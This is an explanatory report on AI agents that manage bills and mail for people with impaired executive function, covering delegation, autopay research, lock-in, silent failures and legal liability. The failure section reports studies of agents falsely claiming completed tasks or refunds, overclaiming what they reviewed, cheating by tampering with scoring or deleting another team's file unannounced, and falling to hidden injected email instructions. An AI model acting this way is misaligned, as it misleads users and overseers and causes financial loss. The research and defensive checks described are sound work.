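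W3C describes several levels of access that the user could choose from. A helper might only give advice, or might see the account and get alerts about risky activity without being able to change anything. At more intrusive levels, the helper can cancel a decision or must approve it first. Joan still makes the decision herself if Alan can only advise her or view the account, but she shares it with him if he has a veto. She should grant a veto only for something specific, such as payments of over £1,000 to someone she has never paid before. Irish law similarly limits its formal "co-decision-makers", who must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable.

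Viewing rights can cover only part of the inbox. Joan's table already limits Alan to letters from her landlord and the benefits office. For any other letter, the agent could tell him that it still needs an answer by Friday without naming the sender, since the name of a debt charity or divorce solicitor would reveal a lot. He couldn't use this alert to check the agent's summary of the letter, but he could ring Joan and suggest they open it together.

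Close relatives are natural supporters, but they also have the most at stake. Most of Hyseni and colleagues' participants were supported mainly by a partner (43%) or a close family member (33%), and some decisions about money directly affected the supporter. If Alan lived in the flat, he would not be a neutral adviser on the lease, and Joan should ideally ask a second person about it. People can also lose control of their money when others see them struggle, as some clients did in the second trial of money managers.

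Joan should be able to see which letters Alan has opened, and to end his access with a single message and no explanation. W3C also suggests regular checks that the arrangement is what the user wants and that nobody is coercing them. Such a check is useless if Alan is watching when Joan receives it, so the agent should send it to her privately. That may be impossible if Alan set up her phone and knows the password, in which case someone outside the family will have to ask her in person.

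## When has too much been handed over?

Joan's agent now pays her phone bill, enters her hospital appointments and drafts her letters to the landlord, so she does far less paperwork than before her stroke. Her daughter might reasonably worry that Joan has given up too much, but counting the tasks she no longer does is a poor way to tell. Disabled people have argued against that kind of counting for decades.

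### Independence as control over help

The independent living movement emerged in the 1970s and 1980s among disabled people struggling against life in institutions. In *What is Independent Living*, Ratzka (2003) explains that its members want the same choices and control in everyday life that other people have, which doesn't mean doing everything by themselves. A man who takes two hours to dress may then be too tired to go out. With an assistant who follows his instructions, he could dress in fifteen minutes and go to work. By Ratzka's definition, the assistant makes him more independent, although he does less for himself.

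*Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026), a review of 70 papers on accessible technology, cites the disability scholar Reindal's observation that professionals tend to define independence by self-care activities, while disabled people tend to define it by control over their own lives.

In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham offered designers interdependence as a complement to independence and "not a prescription". They argued that people create access together and that disabled people contribute more to it than others usually notice. Joan's agent, for example, is useful largely because she worked out which senders matter and what she wants to see.

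An agent can do most of the work without doing too much, as these arguments show. Nobody thinks a company director has lost her independence because an assistant opens her post. Joan could hand over nineteen tasks out of twenty and lose nothing she cares about. Someone else could lose a great deal by handing over just one, such as choosing where to borrow money.

If independence means control over help, a person can lose it by losing that control. Yildiz and Gerling report a fear within the disability movement that talk of interdependence hides the difference between non-disabled people's reliance on each other and the dependence that others impose on disabled people. They also cite an argument that interdependence supports freedom only when the parties have fairly comparable powers. Joan's powers are roughly comparable to her brother's, but not to those of a company with millions of users.

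In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) reviewed 90 papers and concluded that designers should ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" They consider a person dependent when others set the terms, whether that person acts alone or with help. They suggest asking whether people wrote the terms of their help and can revise or refuse them.

### Three tests

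Over-delegation means handing over more than the user would endorse on reflection, can still direct, or can still take back. A user can fail any one of these three tests (endorsement, redirection and exit) while passing the other two. The tests are close to Jang and colleagues' criteria, and nobody has yet tried them on people who use agents.

Priya's agent pays the minimum on her credit card every month. She can change the amount with one message, or cancel the arrangement tomorrow and pay through the bank's app. But she owes £2,000, and the British minimum is normally that month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance. Even if she never uses the card again, the debt will take almost six years to fall to £1,000, and at 20% interest she will have paid nearly £1,700 in interest by then. Priya has some savings and had assumed the debt would be gone in two years. She would not endorse what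 the agent is doing if she saw these figures.

Owen's agent deals with his housing association and arranges repairs. His medication leaves him drowsy until noon, so he has told the agent three times to refuse morning appointments, but it keeps accepting them. He would still much rather have this help than go back to unanswered letters, and his sister would take over if he asked. He endorses the arrangement and can end it, but he cannot change how the agent acts for him.

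Ruth is delighted with her agent, which follows every instruction she gives. Over six years it has opened accounts, agreed two instalment plans and stored the passwords, and the company that runs it provides no way to export any of this. She fails only the test of exit, because if the company closed, she couldn't say whom she owes or when.

Each test needs care when applied to people with impaired executive function. Relatives could use "on reflection" to press their own view, since they may feel sure that Ruth would disapprove if she thought about it properly. The user has to give the answer, after seeing what the agent has done and what it cost. The redirection test should check whether users manage to change things in an ordinary bad week, because a settings page with forty switches doesn't help someone who can't get started on it.

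A person passes the exit test if the work could move to someone they trust, or to another agent, before anything important falls due. This is the easiest test to misapply. Many people in this group got an agent because they could never do the work reliably, so they would all fail if passing meant being able to do it all alone. Requiring that would also bring back the idea of independence that Ratzka rejects.

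### What happened when people stopped looking at bills

Automatic bill payment is the best-studied precedent for handing over such tasks, because millions of households use it and their suppliers kept the records. None of the studies below looked specifically at people with impaired executive function, so their averages may not apply to this group.

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity once they no longer have to look at the bill. The data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, and included more than 14 million monthly household records from 1994 to 2010. Sexton compared the change in customers' electricity use after they enrolled in automatic payment with the change among customers who had not enrolled. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a hot summer.

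According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), households used 4–6% more electricity after enrolling in automatic payment, and businesses used 8% more. Low-income customers on budget billing, which spreads the year's cost evenly over the months, used 7% more. On a $150 monthly bill, 4–6% comes to $6–9. Not all of that is wasted, because the household gets something for it, perhaps a warmer living room.

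People choose when to enrol in automatic payment, and some may enrol just as a change in their lives raises their water use. *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* (Lott, 2017) checked for one such change, a rise in income. Automatic payment raised water use by 2–3% in records of about 150,000 accounts in and around Reno, Nevada. The increase did not differ significantly between cheap and expensive homes, which suggests inattention more than higher income. Use also fell again after customers left automatic payment, although only about 2% did.

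Two details in Lott's results matter for agents. The increase took several years to appear, so a company that checked on its users after three months would have found nothing wrong. And when the utility asked everyone to save water during a drought, customers on automatic payment used about 6% more than the others, on top of the usual gap. Perhaps they had stopped noticing the utility's appeals as well as its prices.

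Someone who pays a heating bill by hand has to look at the amount, and an unusually large one may prompt them to turn the heating down. With automatic payment, they no longer have to remember to pay and so avoid late fees, but they also no longer look at the price each month.

Automating payments can do more harm with a credit card, because the cardholder also has to decide how much to pay. *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,311 British cards whose holders switched to automatic minimum payments in 2013 and 2014 with similar cards whose holders did not. After the switch, the share of monthly payments that cardholders missed fell from about 12% to about 1%. But they also largely stopped making the bigger payments they used to make by hand, and their repayments fell by around 40%, or £148 a month on average.

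A rough calculation shows why that is a bad trade. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) studied about 243,000 newly opened British cards. Cardholders who had paid one late fee and kept paying only by hand had about a 20% chance of another fee each month. At £12 a fee, that is about £29 a year. The £148 shortfall from a single month costs about £30 if it is left on a card for a year at 20% interest. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate from simulations that these lower repayments account for 8.4% of all interest and fees paid by British cardholders.

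Cardholders might have switched because they already planned to pay less, in which case the automatic payment didn't cause the drop. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to rule this out by also using differences in how common switching was across postcode districts, and again found a large fall, but nobody had assigned people to automatic payment at random.

*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 40,708 British cardholders. When some of them set up automatic payment on a new card, the researchers hid the option to pay only the minimum. Use of that option fell from 36.9% to 9.6%, but six months later these people owed no less than the others. Many had chosen a fixed payment barely above the minimum, some made smaller manual payments to compensate, and others set up no automatic payment and missed more payments.

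The most likely explanation is a shortage of cash. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues could see bank balances for some of the cardholders, and half of this group had almost no money in the bank at some point in the three months before they opened the card. For them the automatic minimum may have been a sensible choice, and an agent that paid more would have pushed them into an overdraft.

Both results could be right. Sakaguchi and colleagues studied people who had been making larger payments and stopped, while the experiment hid one option from new customers, many of whom had no spare money. So Priya, who has savings, and a neighbour with an empty account can have identical settings, even though only Priya has handed over too much. Asking whether they are content won't reveal the difference either, because 96% of automatic-minimum payers in a survey that Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite underestimated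 how long they would take to clear a debt. The agent has to show people the date the debt would end.

Some evidence suggests that this works at the right moment. In an online experiment by Sakaguchi and colleagues, 106 people chose to pay the minimum or close to it on an imaginary bill. The researchers then showed them the monthly payments that would clear the debt in one, two or three years, and 78 of them raised their payment. However, the money was not their own, so they could raise the payment without risking an overdraft.

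Sexton suggested a different remedy, in which a payment goes through only after the customer opens an email or clicks a link. That would be a mistake for people who leave envelopes unopened, because it would bring back the missed payments. An agent can pay the bill on time regardless and tell the user that it was 30% higher than last March. It can also look for the cause, as Google's agent did with the heat pump. In this respect an agent could do better than automatic payment, though nobody has measured whether its users would consume less.

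### How permissions grow

People tend to keep the first settings they choose, even when they gave the choice little thought. *To Pay or Autopay?* (Wang, 2024) analysed about 63,000 accounts at an American credit card company that twice changed how many applicants had to link a bank account. Anyone who linked one saw a few screens offering automatic payment. Enrolment in automatic payment fell by 19 percentage points when the company required fewer applicants to link accounts, and rose by 13 when it required more. Customers could change the setting at any time, but their initial choices persisted for at least ten months.

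An agent's permissions can also expand. In January the agent asks before it pays the phone bill. In February it offers to stop asking, and in April it offers to pay the council tax too. In September it finds a cheaper energy tariff and offers to switch suppliers whenever it finds one. By December it is choosing who supplies the user's electricity, and the user has never considered whether they want that. They compared each offer only with the existing arrangement, and each change was small.

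Repeated offers make this worse, because a single yes grants the permission, while a no lasts only until the agent asks again. A user with an even chance of refusing each offer has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of accepting by the third. Someone who is tired of prompts, or who tends to press whatever makes a screen go away, will accept sooner. Withdrawing the permission is harder, since nothing prompts the user to do it.

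A growing list of permissions isn't always a bad sign. A cautious user should probably start small and add tasks as the agent earns their trust, and by December may be very glad not to think about energy tariffs. To check whether the user still wants the additions, the agent could show them January's list next to December's and ask which of the new permissions they would choose today. If the user refuses a permission, the agent could also wait until that review to ask again. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, because they gain from each added permission.

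### When the obstacle was useful

Some people's difficulty in getting things done also keeps them from taking on too much. In *I Have ADHD. My AI Agent Is the Best and Worst Thing*, Jozefiak (2026) writes that before he had an agent, he put most of his ideas on a list he never read again, though he sometimes dropped everything to pursue one. With the agent, he could start a prototype or a small experiment by saying a sentence. He came to think that the old friction "was protecting me from myself". The agent could keep eight projects going at once, but he could attend to only one.

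Jozefiak now limits himself to one to three projects at a time, and he built a feature that nudges him when the number rises or when it is late at night. He does not want to give up the agent. He thinks the benefits outweigh the harm, because it does the routine work that used to stop him from finishing things. He also finds it easier to choose between working prototypes than between vague ideas.

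This is one writer's experience, and his projects were mostly software, so it is weak evidence of how many people with ADHD would have the same trouble. But the same thing could plausibly happen with money. Someone who wants a £240 coffee machine at midnight may give up when they can't find their card, and by morning they may not want it. If an agent already has their card details, they only have to ask it to buy the machine. The Swedish research on ADHD and debt found people applying for credit repeatedly, and an agent could complete those applications much faster than a person could.

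Slowing the agent down can be valuable before a new commitment, such as a purchase, a subscription, a loan or an offer to organise the school fair, but not before every task. Delaying an electricity bill protects nobody, because the user already owes the money. A user could ask the agent to pay existing bills at once but hold new purchases above £50 until the next day, and to start a fourth project only when one of the other three has ended. Many users would probably refuse these limits, as they would a hold on cancelling the rent. Jozefiak's limit is more likely to last than one a company imposed, because he set it after seeing what happened without it.

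### Depending on one company

Ruth's problem is likely to become common, because an agent gets harder to leave as it gets better. It learns which letters she ignores, what she agreed with the water company and how she likes to word a complaint. Teaching a competitor's agent all of this from scratch would be the sort of long, dull, many-step job that she got an agent to avoid, so the company could double its price and still keep her.

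Ruth could be stuck even if the company does nothing wrong. It might close or drop the product, or a bank or shop might refuse to deal with its agent, as Amazon has with Meta's. Human help can end abruptly too. Jang and colleagues mention support that risked collapsing when the one person who championed it left an institution. *Depending on Independence*, a wheelchair user's account of living with assistive technology, describes smart thermostats that failed in winter, which was potentially dangerous. An agent could fail at an equally bad time, such as the week the rent is due. Ruth may also lose the ability to do the work herself through lack of practice, which would leave her with even fewer options.

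Jang and colleagues recommend building assistive technology from separate parts that work with other systems and can be rearranged by users. They base this on how people who use communication aids switch between devices, such as a waterproof one for swimming and a desktop one for longer writing. For paperwork, the most important part to separate is the record. Ruth needs a list of her accounts, due dates, regular payments, unfinished disputes and standing instructions, written so that a person could follow it and stored somewhere the company doesn't control. Her passwords belong in a separate password manager she can open without the agent.

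To check whether Ruth could leave her agent, her brother or a second agent could run the household from the list for one week a year while the usual agent only watches. If they miss a bill, the list is incomplete. This is a better check than whether the agent has an export button, but it takes some effort, and users with nobody to ask would need an advice service or the new company to do it for them. It may be excessive for someone whose agent handles two phone bills, but not for someone in Ruth's position.

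### The cost of handing over too little

For many people with impaired executive function, continuing to handle everything without an agent would be a worse mistake than handing over too much.

Holders of new British credit cards who set up automatic payment after a late fee almost never paid another. Gathergood and colleagues found that those who didn't were as likely to be charged again as before. They had slightly lower debts and made slightly larger repayments than the people who automated, so they were not short of money. Paying late also cost them more than the £12 fee, because interest rates on these cards rose by about two percentage points after a first late fee, and a missed payment can damage a credit record.

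People who automate may be better organised to begin with, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of automation. Wang's study is stronger because the company's rule changes had nothing to do with how organised its customers were. Automatic payment raised the chance of making at least the minimum payment by 20–29 percentage points, more than doubling it. After one of the two rule changes, it also seemed to reduce the share of debts the lender wrote off, but there was no clear effect after the other. These customers generally had low credit scores or short credit histories, so they may resemble people who leave their post unopened more closely than the average cardholder does.

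Well-meaning designers can also make people do too much themselves. Jang and colleagues describe a smartwatch system that was meant to make children more autonomous but reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with their parents. An agent that kept handing tasks back to Joan to protect her independence would make the same error. The test of endorsement applies here too, so someone who has paid late fees for ten years can be asked whether, on reflection, they want to keep handling their bills themselves.

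The two kinds of mistake also differ in timing. A missed rent payment can do serious harm within weeks, whereas the extra water use in Reno took years to show up and amounted to a few per cent. That favours handing over existing bills fairly quickly, provided there is money in the account, and waiting longer to hand over anything that creates a new obligation. With credit cards, the agent can make sure the minimum is paid on time from the first day, while Priya decides how much more to pay.

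## How do tasks fail without anyone noticing?

Handing over existing bills quickly is a good idea only if the agent pays them and someone finds out when it doesn't. A silent failure is a task left undone or done wrongly without the user finding out in time to fix it. People who do their own paperwork have silent failures too, but they usually know roughly which letters they haven't opened. Someone with an agent has good reason to assume that everything is being taken care of.

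### Six ways to fail quietly

Suppose Daniel, who has ADHD, has used an agent for his post and bills for a year. It mostly works well, but a task can still go wrong at six points between the letter arriving and Daniel hearing about the result.

Daniel's agent reads only email and the letters he photographs, so it will miss a parking fine that comes on paper if he doesn't photograph it. An agent can also read a letter and overlook the important part. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that omit safety-critical signals when they are working on a specific task, although they would otherwise report them. An agent looking for amounts due might copy the sum from a gas company's letter and skip the paragraph saying that Daniel's boiler has been recalled.

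The agent may see a task and never start it. For example, Daniel's dentist offers him a Thursday slot if he confirms within a week. The agent asks Daniel whether Thursday suits him, but he doesn't notice the question and the offer expires.

An agent may report that a task succeeded when it failed. For example, it may click the button to pay a water bill and tell the user the bill is paid, even though the page froze before the payment went through.

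The agent may do something plausible but wrong, such as renewing Daniel's travel insurance without declaring his asthma. It may also pay a forged invoice, which can cost him far more. Say a builder has just refitted Daniel's bathroom for £1,850. A thief who has broken into the builder's email account sends an invoice for that amount, with a note that the bank details have changed. The agent matches the invoice to the job in Daniel's calendar and pays it. It reports "Paid the builder £1,850", which is wrong only about who got the money. Daniel finds out three weeks later, when the builder asks to be paid.

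The other party may reject a submission after the agent has closed the task. For example, the agent sends Daniel's claim for a council tax reduction on time, but one attachment is unreadable. The council posts its refusal in an online account that nobody checks any more.

A task may also fail because Daniel doesn't read the agent's report, even if the report is accurate. For example, the agent can't renew his car insurance because his card has expired. It mentions this as item nine of fourteen in its weekly summary, and the policy lapses on Friday.

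Before Daniel had an agent, he would eventually get a red reminder in the post if he hadn't paid a bill. Now the reminder may go to an inbox that the agent reads for him. If the agent has wrongly recorded the bill as paid, it could file the reminder as a duplicate, and Daniel wouldn't know that the bill was still unpaid.

Some deceptive messages target the agent itself. An email can contain instructions to forward a document or pay a new account, perhaps in text too small for a person to notice. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to push AI agents into harmful behaviour, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts broke a model's safeguards, depending on the model. The contestants were determined and could try repeatedly, so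 these figures don't show how often an ordinary scam email would work. But a thief who finds one message that works can send it to everybody who uses the same agent.

### How often agents get it wrong

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to Daniel's situation, *MyPCBench*. They built a computer for an imaginary owner, with 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, a calendar and replicas of popular booking and shopping sites. They gave six AI models 184 tasks based on real requests to personal agents. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks, and 36% of those that involved seven or more apps.

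Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 55% is out of date, but the types of failure are still instructive. The most common was declaring the task finished too early, and the second was skipping an app the task required. A user who sees only the final message would probably mistake either one for success.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks each, all of which involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 (18%) failed. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The traps also included lookalike payees, the closest of them to a forged invoice, but repeat charges and inflated prices accounted for 112 of the 141 scams that worked.

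Results varied widely between models. Three of them (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) made no payment errors and failed only one task each. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it was given, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. A user may not know which model is handling their bills, and a company could switch to a cheaper one without the user noticing a difference in the reports.

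Each model tried each task only once, and a result of 79 out of 80 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The sellers also offered financial data rather than plumbing or electricity. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to test the models.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem very like Daniel's frozen payment page. It tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 12 tasks that required changing something, such as a booking. An agent's first attempt to make the change got an unclear reply. In half the runs, the change had gone through.

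When the reply was unclear but the change had gone through, agents completed 67 of 180 runs, almost as many as the 70 of 180 they completed when the reply was clear. When the reply was unclear and the change hadn't gone through, they completed only 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached an unclear reply, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again. The best closed models would probably do better, since some of the models tested couldn't complete any task even under ordinary conditions. But an unclear reply is a normal event on a payment website, and an agent that carries on as though the payment had worked will leave some bills unpaid.

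A failed task can go unnoticed when the agent reports that it succeeded, so the rate of false reports matters as much as the rate of errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those (36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations) they claimed to have done something they hadn't. One told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card when the database contained no such refund.

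Agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only telecoms allowed this check, so something else about that setting may explain the difference. Advani also looked at tasks in personal apps for email, calendars and payments, where agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures in which they stated an outcome. The models in those tasks were much older, such as GPT-4o.

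Newer models also overstate how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as looking. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report.

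The files were project documents, mathematical proofs and computer code, but the task resembles asking an agent to go through an inbox and find anything that needs attention. Agents that falsely claimed to have looked at every file missed planted problems about 1.8 times as often as agents that had done so.

An agent can complete one step of a task and wrongly report that the whole task succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. In some of these, the agent had inferred the final result from one completed step. An agent that tells Daniel "Your reduction is sorted" when it has only submitted his council tax form would be making the same mistake.

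Gray Swan's tracker measures cheating, which according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without telling anyone. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

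These figures show how often an agent takes an improper shortcut in the test scenarios, so they aren't error rates for household tasks. The scenarios aren't a random sample of household letters and bills, and most electricity bills offer little opportunity to cheat. The measure also leaves out honest mistakes, so an agent could score 0% and still book an appointment for the wrong day. The tracker is better evidence that models differ a great deal in whether they do the job properly when a shortcut is available.

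No study appears to have followed agents through months of real household paperwork and counted their mistakes, so any estimate of how often they fail for people with impaired executive function is a guess.

### Why users don't catch the mistakes

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review examined complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* summarises their explanation as people paying less attention to whatever a machine is handling. That is often sensible, since an agent would be of little use if the user had to check everything it did.

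Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise AI agents. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills used a coding agent on six small tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, so a pass didn't prove the code was right.

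Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. People who often used agents were no better at finding the mistakes than people who rarely did.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the checks had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These samples are small, but if the effect is real, Daniel might read his agent's reports carefully for a few days after a bad error and then stop.

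The participants were adults aged 19 to 35 in a laboratory, wearing eye-tracking glasses, with the work in front of them. By contrast, Daniel would have to remember the report on Sunday evening, stop what he is doing, open it, and compare what the agent did with what he wanted. This takes prospective memory, initiation and self-monitoring, and the agent was supposed to make up for his difficulty with all three.

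Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people who have impaired executive function, so it is unclear how much worse they would do. They may do well once they look. Advanced programmers in the experiment caught 57% of the mistakes and beginners 17%, which suggests that knowing the subject helps, and Daniel may know what his rent should be. His main difficulty is probably looking at all. Someone with dementia may have trouble both looking and knowing what the right amount is.

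Asking users whether their agent makes mistakes won't reveal much either. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, although many more recognised failures from their own experience when they later read examples. The users also tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). A supporter would probably learn more by asking Daniel "Has it ever paid something twice?" than "Is it working well?"

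### A year of small errors

A rough calculation shows how much the user's attention matters. If an agent handles 40 tasks a month, 3% of them fail, and the agent's own checks catch 60% of the failures, then about 5.8 of the 14.4 failures in a year get past the checks. A user who notices half of those will miss about three a year, while one who notices a tenth will miss about five.

The inattentive user misses only two or three more failures a year than the attentive user. Better checks would help more than closer attention. If the agent caught 90% of its failures, only 1.4 a year would get past it. The inattentive user, who notices a tenth of these, would miss 1.3, fewer than half as many as the attentive user misses with the weaker checks. The choice of model can matter even more. At the 18% average failure rate in Chen and colleagues' tests, the inattentive user would miss about 31 failures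 a year.

All these inputs are invented except the 18%, which comes from a test full of dishonest sellers. The calculation is probably optimistic in one respect, because it treats the user as equally likely to notice an error whether or not the agent's checks caught it. Errors that get past the checks are likely to be the plausible ones, which people will also miss more often.

Five missed failures a year may still be a large improvement for someone who, without help, would complete 70% of the same tasks and leave 144 unfinished or wrong. But the comparison also depends on how serious the failures are. Most of the 144 might be late fees and unanswered letters, while one of the five could be paying a forged invoice for £1,850.

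### Checks that don't rely on the user's memory

Four kinds of check could run without Daniel having to remember them. The table shows which failures each could find, based on how the check works. None seems to have been tested on household paperwork.

| Failure | Proof from the payee | Bank statement | Missing-letter alarm | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter never seen | No | Only if a regular payment is missing | Yes, for regular letters | If they go through the paper post |
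| Task never started | Yes, if no receipt arrives | Yes, for regular payments | No | If they see the open tasks |
| False report of success | Yes | Yes, for payments | No | If they see evidence as well as the report |
| Plausible but wrong | Yes, for a forged invoice | Finds double payments and odd sums | No | Often |
| Rejected later | Yes, if it shows acceptance | If expected money doesn't arrive | Yes, if no decision arrives | If they look again later |
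| Report never read | No | No | No | Yes, if they get it too |

Proof from the company or office the agent is dealing with is the strongest check on false reports. The agent would keep the water bill open until the water company's website showed a zero balance, and the benefit claim open until the council had decided. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend showing users evidence from the system, such as screenshots or a short replay, so that they don't have to trust the agent's account. Advani's telecoms result also lends some support to this approach. Proof is harder to get when a company won't deal with agents or takes weeks to answer.

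To guard against forged invoices, the agent has to verify payment details before it pays. It should call the builder on the number from the original quote, because a number in the forged email would reach the thief. Many British banks also check whether the name given for a new payee matches the account, and the agent should stop if it doesn't. The agent needs to call only when a payee is new or its bank details have changed, which probably happens to Daniel only a few times a year. A day's delay in those cases is worth it to avoid a loss that he may never recover.

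Matching bills against the bank statement takes less work, because an ordinary program can flag payments that are missing, duplicated or for the wrong amount. Chen and colleagues found that duplicate payments and prices above the listed one were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failures in their tests, and they recommend checking receipts and prices before the agent pays. Checking afterwards still gives the user a chance to ask for a refund.

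The program has to compare individual payments, because totals can mislead. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent that wrongly paid twice spent $0.013 in total, less than the $0.022 spent by the agent that refused and bought the item elsewhere. The statement is also unlikely to reveal the forged invoice, because the right sum left Daniel's account on the right day. At best, it shows that the money went to an account he had never paid before.

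A letter that never arrives leaves no record to check, but an alarm for overdue letters can catch the problem. If Daniel's electricity bill normally arrives around the 3rd, the alarm goes off if it hasn't come by the 10th. The same method works for insurance renewals and benefit reviews, but not for parking fines, because they have no expected arrival date.

Such an alarm should run separately from the part of the agent that reads the mail, because if the connection to Daniel's inbox breaks, no bills come in and everything looks up to date. The main drawback is false alarms. If Daniel gets 15 regular letters a month and 5% arrive unusually late, there would be about nine false alarms a year. The agent could resolve most of them by checking the company's website, without disturbing Daniel.

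The second reader could be another AI model, but it needs more evidence than the first agent's report. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. When each could flag 10% of the conversations for human review, the best found only 13% of the false claims of success. The models tended to accept claims that sounded confident. A much simpler program, trained on the wording of earlier conversations, found 72%, but half its flags were false alarms and it worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. Newer models may be better judges, but a second model should still compare the agent's claims with the original letter, the payee's record and the bank statement.

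A human reader can spot things that no record contains, such as that Daniel's builder would never write "Dear valued customer". But a friend who checks one correct task after another will get complacent too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The friend could read a letter, write down what Daniel should do, and only then look at what the agent did.

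A friend who only has time to check three of the agent's 40 tasks each month, chosen at random, sees 7.5% of them. If 5.8 failures a year get past the agent's own checks, the friend will find one roughly every two years. Random checks can show whether the agent is generally unreliable, but they will rarely catch a particular mistake in time. The friend's half hour is better spent checking new payees, changed bank details and large sums.

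The friend can also help with the unread report, if Daniel agrees to share it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats oversight quality as something companies can measure, and it is easy to record whether a person has opened a report. After two unopened reports, the agent could send the friend a short message saying that Daniel's car insurance runs out on Friday and his card has expired.

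## Who may act for the user, and who bears the loss?

Suppose Daniel's friend spots the forged builder's invoice a week after the agent paid it £1,850 from Daniel's account. Unless the police catch the thief, the loss will fall on Daniel, his bank or the company that runs the agent. Lawyers know a fair amount about who would bear the loss if a human helper had made the payment, but much less about who bears it when an agent did.

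### Five ways to handle another adult's money

Relatives and professionals already handle other adults' money in several ways. The table gives the usual position in Britain and the United States, but details vary between countries and states.

| Arrangement | Who authorises it | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The user, usually against the bank's terms | Few that anyone has spelled out | Nobody, unless the user looks |
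| Delegated account access | The user, on the bank's form | Follow the user's instructions | The user; the bank can see who made each payment |
| Power of attorney | The user, while they have capacity | Loyalty, care, staying within the powers granted | A court or public office, mostly after a complaint |
| Representative payee | The benefits agency | Spend the benefit on the person's needs and keep records | The agency |
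| Guardianship | A court | Act for the person within the court's order and keep accounts | The court or a public office |

A power of attorney is the closest match to what Daniel wants from his agent, because he would choose the helper, who could handle many kinds of business. It also makes the helper a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests before their own. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, gives Washington State's rules as an example. There, the helper must follow the user's reasonable expectations as far as the helper knows them, otherwise act in the user's best interest, and avoid conflicts of interest.

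An AI agent holds none of these roles. In England, only an adult or a trust corporation can hold a lasting power of attorney over money. American law defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under that person's control. Lawyers and bankers at a 2025 symposium debated whether this definition could cover software, and the Consumer Bankers Association left the question open. But software can't agree to a duty or pay damages for breaching one, so any duty to Daniel would have to fall on the company that runs it.

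It is unclear whether the company has such a duty. An estate agent who takes money from someone other than the homebuyer they represent must tell the buyer and get their consent. If the law treated an AI company the same way, the company would have to tell Daniel about any commission from an energy supplier. If not, he would have to rely on general consumer law, under which hiding the commission could still count as deception.

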